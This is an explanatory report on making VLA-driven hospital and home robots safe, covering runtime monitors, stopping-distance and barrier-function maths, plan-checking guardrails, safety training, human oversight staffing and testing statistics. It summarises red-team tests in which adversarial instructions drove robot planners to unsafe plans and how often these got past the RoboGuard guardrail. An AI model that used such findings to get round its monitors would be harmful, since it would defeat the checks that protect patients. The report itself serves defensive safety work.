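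The monitor has to check whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe. A monitor that checks only for contact would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet (60 cm) from a wall and moving at 100 mph (160 km/h). It hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

Suppose the delivery drone flies towards the school playground at 15 m/s, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 7.5 m before it starts to brake and another 22.5 m while braking, so the monitor has to intervene at least 30 m from the playground, and earlier if there is a tailwind. The backup must also keep the drone somewhere safe. A drone with several rotors can hover until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying, so its backup might be to circle over an empty field.

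If the monitor switches too late, it fails, and if it switches too early, the robot gets little done. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) therefore treats the switching rule as the critical part of the design. The rule for switching back also matters, because a robot that returned to its VLA as soon as a patient stepped away might lurch forward and stop several times beside her bed. The hospital could require the patient to stay clear for three seconds before the robot switches back.

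Runtime assurance suits a robot whose maker replaces its language model every few months, because the safety argument doesn't depend on the model. Engineers don't need to re-verify the monitor and the backup after each update, as long as the robot's body and sensors stay the same. The supplier can test the monitor directly by replacing the VLA with a program written to walk the robot towards a dummy. The monitor should stop the robot every time. The assessor should also check that no service mode or remote-control link can reach the motors without going through the monitor.

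Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance still requires some confidence in the primary controller. If the monitor has to intervene constantly, even a rare fault in the monitor will eventually matter.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

The simplest rule for a monitor is to stop the robot before anyone comes too close. To calculate the distance, engineers assume that a person walks straight towards the robot while it reacts and brakes:

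S = v_p(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + ½v_r t_b + C

Here v_p and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the reaction time, t_b is the braking time, and C is a margin for sensing errors. The ½ is included because a robot that brakes evenly averages half its original speed while stopping.

The figures for the ward robot assume that the person walks at 1.6 m/s and that the robot takes 0.1 s to react and 0.4 s to brake from 1 m/s. The last column assumes that the robot walks more slowly and brakes at the same rate.

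| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.80 m | 0.35 m |
| Robot's travel during its reaction | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.20 m | 0.02 m |
| Margin for sensing errors | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.30 m** | **0.60 m** |

Most of the 1.3 m comes from the person's movement, which the robot can't control. Slowing the robot still helps a great deal, because it shortens the time the person has to approach.

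Suppose the robot takes up the 0.6 m next to one wall of a corridor, and a person the 0.5 m next to the other. In a corridor 2.4 m wide, the gap between them is 1.3 m, which is just enough for the robot to keep walking at 1 m/s, provided neither strays from the wall. In a corridor 1.8 m wide, the gap is only 0.7 m, so the robot has to stop for everyone who passes or slow to 0.3 m/s. At that speed, walking 20 m takes more than a minute instead of 20 seconds. A hospital should therefore measure its corridors before it accepts a supplier's delivery times.

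Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the required distance. If the robot had to wait four seconds for a language model to decide whether to stop, it would need to stay more than 11 m away from people. For a child running at 3 m/s, the required distance rises from 1.3 m to 2 m.

The calculation fails in some situations. A patient who steps out from behind a curtain may already be too close when the sensors first detect her, so the robot should pass curtains slowly and still has to meet the contact limits. The calculation also treats a stopped robot as harmless, but a 1.7 m humanoid that falls over while stopping can land on someone 1.3 m away.

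### Slowing down as the gap closes

A robot that stops abruptly at a fixed distance moves jerkily. A control barrier function makes it slow down gradually instead. The function, h, gives a number for each situation, and the safe set is all the situations where h ≥ 0. If the robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from a person, and d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.5.

The monitor allows only movements that satisfy this condition:

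dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. When h reaches zero, the condition no longer allows h to fall. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, as long as its measurements are correct and it can always carry out a permitted movement.

When the person is 1.5 m away, h is 1 m. If α is 1 per second, h may fall at no more than 1 m/s, so the robot and the person may approach each other at no more than that speed. The limit drops to 0.5 m/s at a distance of 1 m and to 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m. A robot that started 1.5 m from someone standing still and always approached at the limit would be 0.87 m away after one second and 0.55 m away after three, and would never reach 0.5 m.

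A program can apply this rule without information about the VLA's task. Many times a second, it selects the permitted command closest to the VLA's. If the VLA commands 0.8 m/s when the person is 1.5 m away, the program leaves the command unchanged. At 1 m, it reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s. The robot can still step sideways around the person, because that hardly reduces the distance.

With α at 0.25, the robot could approach at only 0.25 m/s from 1.5 m away, which would be slow on a busy ward. But a high α can require harder braking than the robot's legs can manage. Hobbs and colleagues derive a maximum safe speed of √(2as) for a machine that brakes at a rate a with distance s left. The ward robot brakes at 2.5 m/s², so with 0.2 m left it can stop from 1 m/s, but an α of 10 would let it move at 2 m/s there.

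The closing speed also includes the person's own movement. If a nurse walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s from 1.5 m away, the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s. If a wall blocks its way, no command satisfies the condition, and the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. The supplier should be able to say what the robot does in that case. Standing still with its arms close to its body may be the best remaining option.

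### Checking a plan against rules for the scene

Distance rules don't stop a robot from carrying the wrong drug or entering a room during an examination. If the planner writes out its steps, a program can check them for such errors before the robot moves. General rules such as "do not harm anyone" are too vague for this check, so a person or a system first has to turn them into specific rules for the scene.

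Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a system called RoboGuard that does this with a second language model. In their tests, its general rules were to respect privacy, avoid physical harm and stay out of potentially hazardous areas. On the ward, the method would work like this:

1. The hospital writes its general rules and lists what the robot can do, such as "go to" and "pick up".
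2. The robot keeps a map of the rooms, objects and people it has detected.
3. The second model reads the rules and the map, but never the user's instruction. It writes specific rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. One might be "do not enter room 4 until the examination is over".
4. An ordinary program goes through the proposed plan step by step. If the plan breaks a rule, the program replaces it with one that satisfies the rules.

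The second model doesn't see the instruction, so a user can't manipulate it into writing lax rules. The program in the last step mathematically guarantees only that the plan obeys the specific rules. If the second model leaves out the rule about room 4, the program will approve a plan to enter that room.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with instructions written to make a planner produce harmful plans. The most effective set of instructions led to unsafe behaviour in 92.3% of simulated trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. All the safe tasks still went ahead. When attackers could see RoboGuard's internal workings, the unsafe rate rose to 5.2%. In a smaller trial with a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests and allowed all ten safe ones.

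These are good results, but 2.3% is still a lot if someone can keep trying. If attempts were independent, a person who made 30 would have about an even chance of getting one through. The hospital should limit repeated attempts and alert staff to them.

The remaining failures came from the second model's rules. In some trials, for instance, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. It also did much worse when it wrote the rules without first reasoning step by step, which raised the unsafe rate from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of simulated offices. A supplier that shortened the reasoning to make its robot respond faster could weaken the safeguard without changing any of the general rules.

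### Combining the two methods

Plan-checking doesn't work directly on a VLA, which outputs movements instead of a list of steps. CORE, a later system described in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by turning rules into areas on a map. A vision-language model uses the camera image to identify areas to avoid, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign or the space between two traffic cones. Other software locates these areas on the map, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of them.

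The researchers tried CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 runs, the robot's ordinary controller steered it toward a place it shouldn't go.

| Safeguard | Unsafe runs prevented | Safe runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Rules written before the run | 5 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| CORE | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Obstacle avoidance did not help because the robot could enter each forbidden area without hitting anything. In tests on a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, CORE prevented 13 of 15 unsafe runs and allowed 13 of 15 safe ones.

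None of CORE's failures came from the barrier function. The vision-language model sometimes missed a rule or wrote one that was too strict, and the mapping software sometimes put an area in the wrong place or failed to detect an object. The model also took about four seconds per image. A robot walking at 1 m/s covers 4 m in that time, so it could enter a forbidden area before the model identified the area. CORE is therefore more useful for keeping robots away from wet floors and cordons than from moving people.

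### Should safety be part of the model or separate from it?

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on such external safeguards. In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that robots need layered safeguards that take account of context. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists the three they propose: explicit rules for the model, safety checks at several stages, and training data that includes safety information. Hamed Hassani, a co-author of the paper, says in the Penn Engineering article that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end".

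Kim and colleagues put more weight on separation. Their design has a decision gate that checks plans and an action gate that checks movements, and every command must pass through the safeguards before it reaches the motors. They argue that a well-trained model behaves better on average, but that nothing stops it in situations its training didn't cover.

The alternative is to train safe behaviour into the VLA. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this in simulated homes. A robot normally learns by earning points for completing tasks. Here, the training program also kept a separate score for violations, such as hitting furniture, knocking over fragile objects or touching a lit stove. It trained the model to earn as many points as possible while keeping the expected total violation score below a limit. If that score was too high, the program increased the penalty for violations,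 and the model learned to avoid them.

Compared with the best earlier method, SafeVLA reduced the total points for safety violations by 83.58% and completed slightly more tasks, so the approach doesn't have to make a robot less useful. But training didn't eliminate violations. In the task closest to the ward robot's job, finding an object and picking it up, the average was still 8.1 points per attempt, down from 43.4. This doesn't necessarily mean eight separate accidents, because some violations, such as touching dangerous equipment, add a point for every moment they last.

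The limit also applies to the average, so a robot could meet it even if it was dangerous in one delivery out of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA reduced rare and severe failures too, but the method doesn't rule them out. *VLSA* (2025) criticises such training for treating safety as a soft goal and proposes a separate layer that enforces hard limits while the robot runs. *ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps safety in the training but teaches the model to recover near the edge of the safe region instead of trading safety against points. It reports penalties for unsafe behaviour 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) notes that SafeVLA's penalty measure is defined only for its own simulator, so a hospital can't convert it into an injury rate.

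Safety training and monitoring work well together. Suppose a VLA without safety training makes the monitor intervene ten times a day, and the monitor fails once in 1,000 interventions, or once every 100 days. If training cut dangerous commands by the same proportion as SafeVLA cut safety violations in simulation, the monitor would fail about once every 600 days. The monitor contributes far more to that result than the training does, and the hospital can test the monitor separately. If a supplier offers only a safety-trained model, the hospital has to rely on an average from a simulator.

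### When the monitor has the same blind spot

A monitor also relies on sensors. If the VLA misses a patient under a white blanket because the camera image is overexposed, a monitor that uses the same image will probably miss her too. Suppose each of them overlooks one person in 100. Both will overlook the same person one time in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in 100 if they always fail together, because the monitor then catches none of the people the VLA misses.

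Kim and colleagues want the safeguard to share no training with the model it checks. They concede that this is hard to ensure when both are large models, because models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data. A hospital therefore gains little from a second language model if it is another version of the first.

This difficulty is worse for a policy that relies on training alone, because nothing else checks its perception. It is also a reason to give the monitor a different kind of sensor from the VLA's. A laser scanner measures distance without recognising a person, so a white blanket or an unusual posture matters less. But a scanner mounted near the floor can miss an arm hanging over the side of a bed. The assessor should ask which sensors the monitor shares with the VLA, then cover or dazzle each one in turn while a dummy is in the robot's path.

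### When stopping is dangerous

Many monitors respond to danger by stopping the machine. Robey, who led the *Science Robotics* paper, says this was often enough in the past, when engineers could anticipate most risks. Stopping is less suitable for a humanoid that can fall when its power goes off, or for a robot that would block the doorway of a room where a patient is in cardiac arrest.

Kim and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child runs towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make it freeze, still holding the pan within the child's reach. In their design, the decision gate lets the robot continue if the action gate can keep it 1 m from the child instead of the usual 0.3 m. The robot slows down, goes round the child and puts the pan down farther away.

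This is a better response, but it is much harder to verify than a stop because the monitor has to detect the child, estimate where she is going and find a clear surface for the pan. Separate safety margins can also add up. If the planner, the plan-checker and the barrier function each add half a metre, the robot may never get through a door.

Training has an advantage here because a model can practise many ways out of a bad situation, but an external safeguard can use that knowledge too. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a movement can pass an immediate safety check and still lead the robot into a dead end. In one simulated search for an apple, a vision-language-action (VLA) model failed and accumulated a safety penalty of 23. A filter that checked only the next movement reduced the penalty to 3, but the robot stopped before reaching the apple.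 The paper's filter, which also favours movements that leave a safe way to finish the task, reached the apple with a penalty of 11.

Across six settings in SafeVLA's simulator, this filter lowered the average cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, with little change in how often the robot succeeded. The apple example also shows that a lower cost doesn't always mean a better outcome. Giving up is harmless when a robot is fetching an apple, but it may not be when the robot is bringing urgently needed supplies to a ward.

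The ward robot needs more than one fallback action. It might stand still in an open corridor, move clear of a doorway, and put down what it is carrying before it sits. The hospital should limit the robot's job so that one of these actions is always possible, which is a good reason to keep the ban on hot liquids.

### Harms that have no distance

A control barrier function can only limit something measurable, such as the distance to a person, the speed of a hand or the height of a drone, so it doesn't work for most failures of decision safety. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) calls for keeping safety separate from the model's decisions, with zones around people that the robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. These safeguards could keep a swinging arm away from a patient's face, but they wouldn't stop the robot from bringing her the wrong drug.

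CORE's results show that software can express some of these harms as distances the robot must keep, such as staying off a wet floor or out of a child's reach. Distance limits don't help with harms that have no location, such as the robot repeating a patient's diagnosis in front of her visitors. The hospital could prevent that by forbidding the robot to speak about patients at all.

Plan-checking covers more of these harms, but only if the map includes the relevant fact. A rule against potassium chloride can't work if the map lists "bag" without the name of the drug. SafeVLA has a similar gap, because the violations in its training are mostly physical, such as collisions and falling objects. Wider training could include privacy and medication errors, but current models often choose the wrong response even after they identify a hazard.

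For a serious harm that the hospital can name in advance, a simple device is usually better than either approach. For example, the barcode check in the supply room could keep the door locked until the bag matches the order, which requires no medical knowledge. The check will still fail if somebody put the wrong barcode on the bag, so the nurse has to read the label as well.

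## People who supervise, take over and stop the machine

What suppliers call human oversight covers four jobs: approving a plan before the robot moves, watching the robot, taking over its controls, and stopping it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a safety case should also name who does each job at every hour the robot is in use.

### Four jobs, on a ward and in a home

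On the ward, the jobs might look like this:

| Job | What the person has to see | Time to act | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The item, the room and anything unusual, in plain words | Minutes, because the robot waits | How to recognise a wrong plan and reject it |
| Watching | The robot and everyone near it, without a break | A second or two | What normal behaviour looks like |
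| Taking over | Live pictures, what the robot is holding, and whether it is balanced | Up to a minute, if the robot can stand still safely | Many hours of practice on this model, including with a slow connection |
| Stopping | Only the danger | About a second | Where the button is, and what the robot does afterwards |

Of the three roles, taking over the machine requires the most skill, while stopping it should require the least because the nearest person may be a visitor. At the robotaxi company Waymo, remote assistants only advise the cars, and only a small team that handles crashes and safety incidents may move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo also checks its assistants' driving records, colour vision and spatial recognition (Waymo, 2026). A hospital could reasonably expect similar checks on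 anyone who remotely drives a 70 kg robot past its patients.

At night, the only adult in a home may be asleep or too frail to reach the robot. She can approve a list of jobs before bed, but she can't watch the robot do them. A remote operator could take over if the robot got stuck, but the operators of 1X's home robot NEO need the owner's approval to take control, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). This protects the owner's privacy, but she can't give approval if she is unconscious. She would have to agree beforehand that an operator may connect after an alarm.

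The simplest rule for such a home is to keep the robot seated at its charger whenever nobody present can stop it. The resident then goes without some useful services, such as having a glass of water brought at three in the morning.

### When attention lapses

People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Psychologists found in the 1940s that observers looking for rare signals miss more of them within about half an hour. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been distracted by her phone. A more reliable robot can make this problem worse, because its supervisor has less reason to look closely.

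Network delay also slows a remote operator's response. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad, according to Particle's *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. The delay occurs twice, once as the video travels to the operator and again as the command travels back. In driving simulators, people typically need two to three seconds to take back control after an alarm. If the operator took two seconds and the network delays matched Waymo's, a ward robot would walk about 2.4 m before it responded, and a drone at 15 m/s would fly about 36 m.

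Waymo's design doesn't depend on such fast reactions. Its assistants answer requests from the cars instead of passively watching live video, and a car can reject their advice. The same design would suit the ward. The robot's own safety equipment would have to prevent collisions, and people would handle problems that can wait.

There is little public data on how well remote assistance works. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey questioned seven self-driving vehicle companies, and none disclosed how often their remote staff intervene. Delays in remote assistance varied, and the companies seem to decide for themselves how much delay is unsafe. Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that a vehicle with no safety driver on board needs far stricter remote safeguards than one with a human backup. By the same reasoning,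 a robot alone with a frail person needs stricter safeguards than one on a staffed ward.

A hospital can test how well its nurses check a robot's plans by occasionally sending them a plan with a deliberate mistake, such as the wrong room, and cancelling it before the robot moves. If nurses approve three of 30 such plans, the hospital shouldn't assume in its safety case that they catch more than about 90% of errors.

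### How many robots one person can help

Suppose each robot asks for help twice an hour and each request takes three minutes. One robot then takes up six minutes of an operator's hour, so ten robots would fill it completely. Waits become long well before that, because requests arrive at random and sometimes overlap. In a simple queue, the mean wait in minutes is:

W = 3 × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the operator's time that the requests take up.

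| Robots per operator | Operator's time taken | Mean wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 1.3 minutes | 24% |
| 5 | 50% | 3 minutes | 42% |
| 7 | 70% | 7 minutes | 63% |
| 9 | 90% | 27 minutes | 87% |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all |

A waiting robot makes no new requests, and correcting the model for this reduces the mean wait for seven robots to about two and a half minutes. An assessor should still treat both figures as rough, because they assume that requests are independent, and the power cut in San Francisco showed that hundreds of machines can need help on the same evening.

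A robot can safely wait seven minutes for remote help in an empty corridor, but in a doorway it may block staff who need to push a bed through within seconds. A drone with five minutes of spare battery would have to land before anyone answered. If a robot has trapped a patient's hand, it can't wait at all. The robot should move to a place where it can wait safely before it asks for remote help, and somebody nearby has to deal with anything that can't wait.

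Sharing operators among robots greatly shortens the average wait. If four operators each had five robots of their own, the mean wait would be three minutes. If the same four answered requests from all 20 robots in a single queue, it would be about 16 seconds. But if a fault made all 20 robots send requests at once, the last would still wait about 12 minutes.

Four posts staffed around the clock need about 18 full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. This staffing could offset the labour saved by having machines carry the saline.

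The published ratios are much higher. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Zipline (2026), the drone delivery company, lists a ratio of one pilot to 100 aircraft among its key approvals. If operators are to be busy no more than 70% of the time, each Waymo car could use an average of about one minute of help per hour (more if others are parked), and each Zipline drone about 25 seconds. The ward robot in the example needs six minutes. A supplier that quotes a ratio should therefore also state how often its robots need help and how long it takes each time.

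### Robots that ask when they are unsure

A robot can avoid some mistakes by asking people for help, but if it asks too often, it needs more operators. A language model's apparent confidence is a poor guide to when the robot should ask, because the model can sound sure and be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method for making this decision.

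Suppose a nurse says "put it on the table", and the room has a bedside table and an overbed table. KnowNo would work like this:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns each option a probability, such as 0.55 for the bedside table, 0.30 for the overbed table and 0.15 for the rest together.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
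4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If there are several, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to limit how often the correct answer gets left out. Developers collect N examples and label the correct option in each. Each example's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct option. The developers sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate they will accept.

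With 400 examples and an accepted error rate of 15%, this is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, the software keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. Both tables qualify, so the robot asks which one to use.

If a new situation comes from the same mix as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the correct option has at least an 85% chance of staying on the list. The 85% is an average over possible sets of examples, so Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold slightly to be 99% sure that their particular set meets the target. For a job with several steps, they score each example by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole job.

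The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because the robot then asks for help more often. In kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, a robot using Google's PaLM 2 asked for help 67% of the time. In a test without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 needed help 86% of the time.

The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of the kitchen trials but completed only 76% of the tasks, compared with 51% without any help. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out its plan, and in some trials one of these assumptions evidently failed. In a separate task, the robot sorted toy food in several steps. It asked for help in 92% of trials and succeeded in 74%, close to the target of 75%.

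These targets are far too low for a ward. At 60 deliveries a day, an error rate of 15% allows nine wrong choices, and under the guarantee, choosing the wrong table counts the same as choosing the wrong drug. For an error rate of one in 1,000, the hospital would need at least 999 labelled examples. With only 999, the highest score would set the threshold, so a single odd example could make the robot ask about almost everything.

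The hospital would also need new examples after it moved the robot to another ward or replaced its model. The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly, so it doesn't hold if a nurse always taps the first option. KnowNo helps reduce unnecessary questions, but a barcode check is a better way to prevent drug errors.

Newer tests such as EmbodiSafety and ASIMOV-Agentic also check whether a model asks for help when it should, but they don't provide a statistical guarantee like KnowNo's.

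### When people give conflicting orders

When a robot asks a question, two people may give different answers. A ward can settle the likely conflicts in advance:

| Conflict | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|
| Two nurses send the robot to different rooms | The first order stands until a senior nurse changes it, and both nurses get a message |
| A nurse sends the robot into a room and the patient objects | The robot waits outside and calls the nurse |
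| A visitor says that the robot has the wrong bag | The robot stops and calls a nurse, but the visitor can't choose another bag |
| A child tells it to come closer | The robot stays where it is, though it would obey "stop" |
| A remote operator wants to continue and a nurse says no | The nurse decides, because she can see the whole room |

In most of these cases, the robot follows whoever wants it to do less until a responsible member of staff decides. The drawback is that a confused patient might turn away supplies she needs, and the nurse would then have to take them in herself.

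Authority is less clear in a home. The person who bought the robot may be the resident's son, and a paid carer may use it more than either of them. 1X's product page, *NEO*, says owners can pilot the robot from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a VR device. A son could use this to check on his mother after a fall, but he could also look around her bedroom without asking. Rules for 1X's employees don't prevent this. The person in the room should be able to end any remote session, whoever paid for the robot.

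### An off switch that anyone can use

All these rules depend on software, so the demand for a physical switch is sound. Amazon's wheeled home robot Astro has a button that protects people's privacy by disconnecting the power to the robot's microphones, cameras and navigation sensors. A red light then comes on, and the robot can't move.

A humanoid can fall when it loses power, so it is safer to use two separate buttons. One should have the robot sit down before it stops, and the other should switch off its cameras and microphones once it is seated.

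The stop button also has to be within reach of people but out of reach of the robot's arms. A patient in bed can't reach a button on the robot's back, so she needs one on her nurse-call cord. In a home, a frail resident could wear one around her neck, as many already wear an alarm. A wireless button can fail, so the robot still needs a wired one on its body. The assessor should have the weakest expected user press each button with the Wi-Fi switched off.

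### Remote operators and cameras in the home

In 1X's Expert Mode, an employee drives NEO during a booked session. SMARTmania reports that these operators work in the United States and that the owner has to admit them by voice command or phone. The operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye level and, according to BGR, can also hear what is going on.

1X also promises that it can blur people in the picture and that owners can mark rooms as off limits, but reports differ on the details. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes blurring only for people who don't wish to appear, and room limits that apply when the robot is under remote control. SMARTmania reports that the robot won't enter those rooms at all, and points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the kitchen table. A buyer should find out whether blurring is on by default and test it with somebody who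 is partly hidden or reflected in a mirror.

The owner's consent covers both the session and the use of recordings for training. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told The Wall Street Journal that this is a "social contract", because the company can't improve the product without customers' data. 1X says owners can opt out of this use at any time, but opting out late may not achieve much. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), says that once a model has learned from somebody's data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". She also warns that the police could obtain recordings with a search warrant.

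Signed consent and contracts don't always prevent harm. In 2020, test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum photographed the homes of people who had agreed to help train its software. SMARTmania reports that contract workers labelling the pictures in Venezuela shared some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed groups on social media. The companies called this a breach of contract.

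It is safer not to collect such pictures. Weave Robotics' Isaac 0 is a stationary laundry-folding robot, and remote workers help it with difficult folds. According to Trend Hunter's *Weave Robotics Unveiled the 'Isaac 0' Home Laundry Robot*, the company says these workers receive only limited camera and diagnostic feeds and that it collects no audio. A robot that moves around the house can't limit its view as easily, but its operator may not need audio for tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

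Visitors have the least protection, because the owner consents on their behalf. The lights around NEO's ears change colour while an operator is connected, but they also show other things, such as the battery level, and a guest is unlikely to know what the signals mean. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated the day before orders for NEO opened, covers the company's website, orders and job applicants. It doesn't mention the robot's cameras, its remote operators or visitors, so a buyer should ask for a separate notice that covers them.

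The *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice* from Cognite, a Norwegian software company, is a better model for telling bystanders what a robot records. The robot carries a large QR code that links to the notice, which explains that it captures video, sound and heat signatures. The company automatically blurs faces in any stored images and keeps data only as long as it needs to investigate near misses and anomalies. The notice also tells people to stay 2 m away and bans children from coming near. These rules are workable at a trade fair but hardly possible to follow in a family kitchen.

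A patient in bed can't scan a code on a robot in the corridor, so a ward needs a plain sign at each door and a nurse who explains it. In a home, the robot could announce aloud that a remote operator is about to connect and wait for everyone present to agree. A carer who works there every day can't leave if she objects, as a guest can, so she should be able to refuse without explaining herself to her employer.

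## How much testing is enough

How closely people need to supervise a robot depends on how often it fails. Suppliers usually quote a success rate per task, but even a high rate can mean frequent failures in daily use. If a robot succeeds in 99% of its tasks and does 50 a day, the chance of a day without a failure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

| Success per task | Days without a failure | Failures a year |
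|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | About 1,800 |
| 99% | 60% | About 180 |
| 99.9% | 95% | About 18 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | About 2 |

The assessor also has to find out what the supplier counts as one task. If a delivery has five steps and each works 99% of the time, only about 95% of deliveries succeed. The table treats failures as independent. If they come in clusters, for example after somebody rearranges the supply room, more days pass without a failure, but the days with failures have more of them.

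Most failures only waste time. When a hospital robot drops a bag of saline or stands in the corridor until somebody comes, a nurse loses a few minutes. A success rate counts these failures the same as ones that injure people, and it can miss injuries altogether. *Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, describes a robot arm that had to touch a person's outstretched finger. It found the finger but used the strong force of its gripper, and a scorer could still count that as a success.

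The hospital therefore needs separate figures for the share of deliveries that fail and the number of injuries per hour of use. A few hundred deliveries give a fair estimate of the failure rate. Estimating the injury rate takes far longer, because serious injuries should be very rare.

### The rule of three

If the robot makes n deliveries without bringing the wrong bag, its error rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n deliveries without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate. After 300 correct deliveries, the robot could still be making one error in 100, which is about four wrong bags a week at 60 deliveries a day.

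The rule also applies to hours. To support a claim of less than one serious injury per million hours, an assessor needs about three million hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would take 375 days to reach that total, and a single robot running day and night would take 342 years. If one serious injury happens during that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

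A robot that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing three million hours without an injury. Even a robot ten times safer than the target has only a 74% chance.

Driverless cars have the same problem. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the American rate of about one death per 100 million miles. That would take a fleet of 100 cars more than 12 years of driving around the clock. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concludes that the industry needs other ways to test safety and that regulations will have to adapt.

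The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same throughout, which is doubtful for robots in homes. Suppose 1,000 homes average one injury per million hours, but ten of them have steep stairs and a crawling baby, and average 50. The other 990 then average about 0.5, so half of all injuries happen in 1% of the homes. The overall average is almost useless to a family in one of those ten homes, because their risk is 50 times the average.

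New software causes a similar problem. If the maker replaces the model every three months, the fleet of 1,000 robots collects about 730,000 hours on each version, which supports a claim of less than one injury per 240,000 hours. The maker can add hours from older versions only if it can show that the change doesn't affect the risk. That is easier to show if a separate monitor prevents the injuries and stays the same across versions. The maker shouldn't count hours that robots spend at the charger.

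### How robot models perform in unfamiliar rooms

Researchers have run thousands of trials to measure ordinary failures. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test outside laboratories, compared five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models. Operators ran two systems one after the other on the same task under the same conditions, without knowing which was which. They made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. The general-purpose models did about as well as the VLAs, but none completed tasks reliably.

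The humanoid results are worse. The VLAs that controlled a Unitree G1 had first trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site, but none completed any of the five tasks. Their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. They would presumably do worse in an unfamiliar room. The ranking of the models also changed greatly between types of robot, so a hospital shouldn't rely on results from a different type of robot.

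*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 4,284 runs of seven models at seven universities, all on the same type of robot arm. The models were fairly good at picking up and pushing objects but often failed with tools, cloth and detailed instructions. A conventional test, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per model, ranked the models much less accurately. So a supplier's short list of standard tasks may also be misleading.

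Several of the researchers behind RoboArena had also helped develop its strongest model, but the evaluators didn't know which model they were testing, which reduces the risk of bias. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams later volunteered as evaluators but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations. RoboArena now marks models that have few results.

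GRASP Lab tested π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the American company Physical Intelligence, in over 300 trials in a kitchen. The lab reports a success rate of 20–50% on simple tasks but says the trials weren't a comprehensive evaluation. With a toy toilet, the robot always failed when told "Close the toilet" but always succeeded when told "Close the white lid of the toilet". The arm also sometimes hit or gripped a person's hand.

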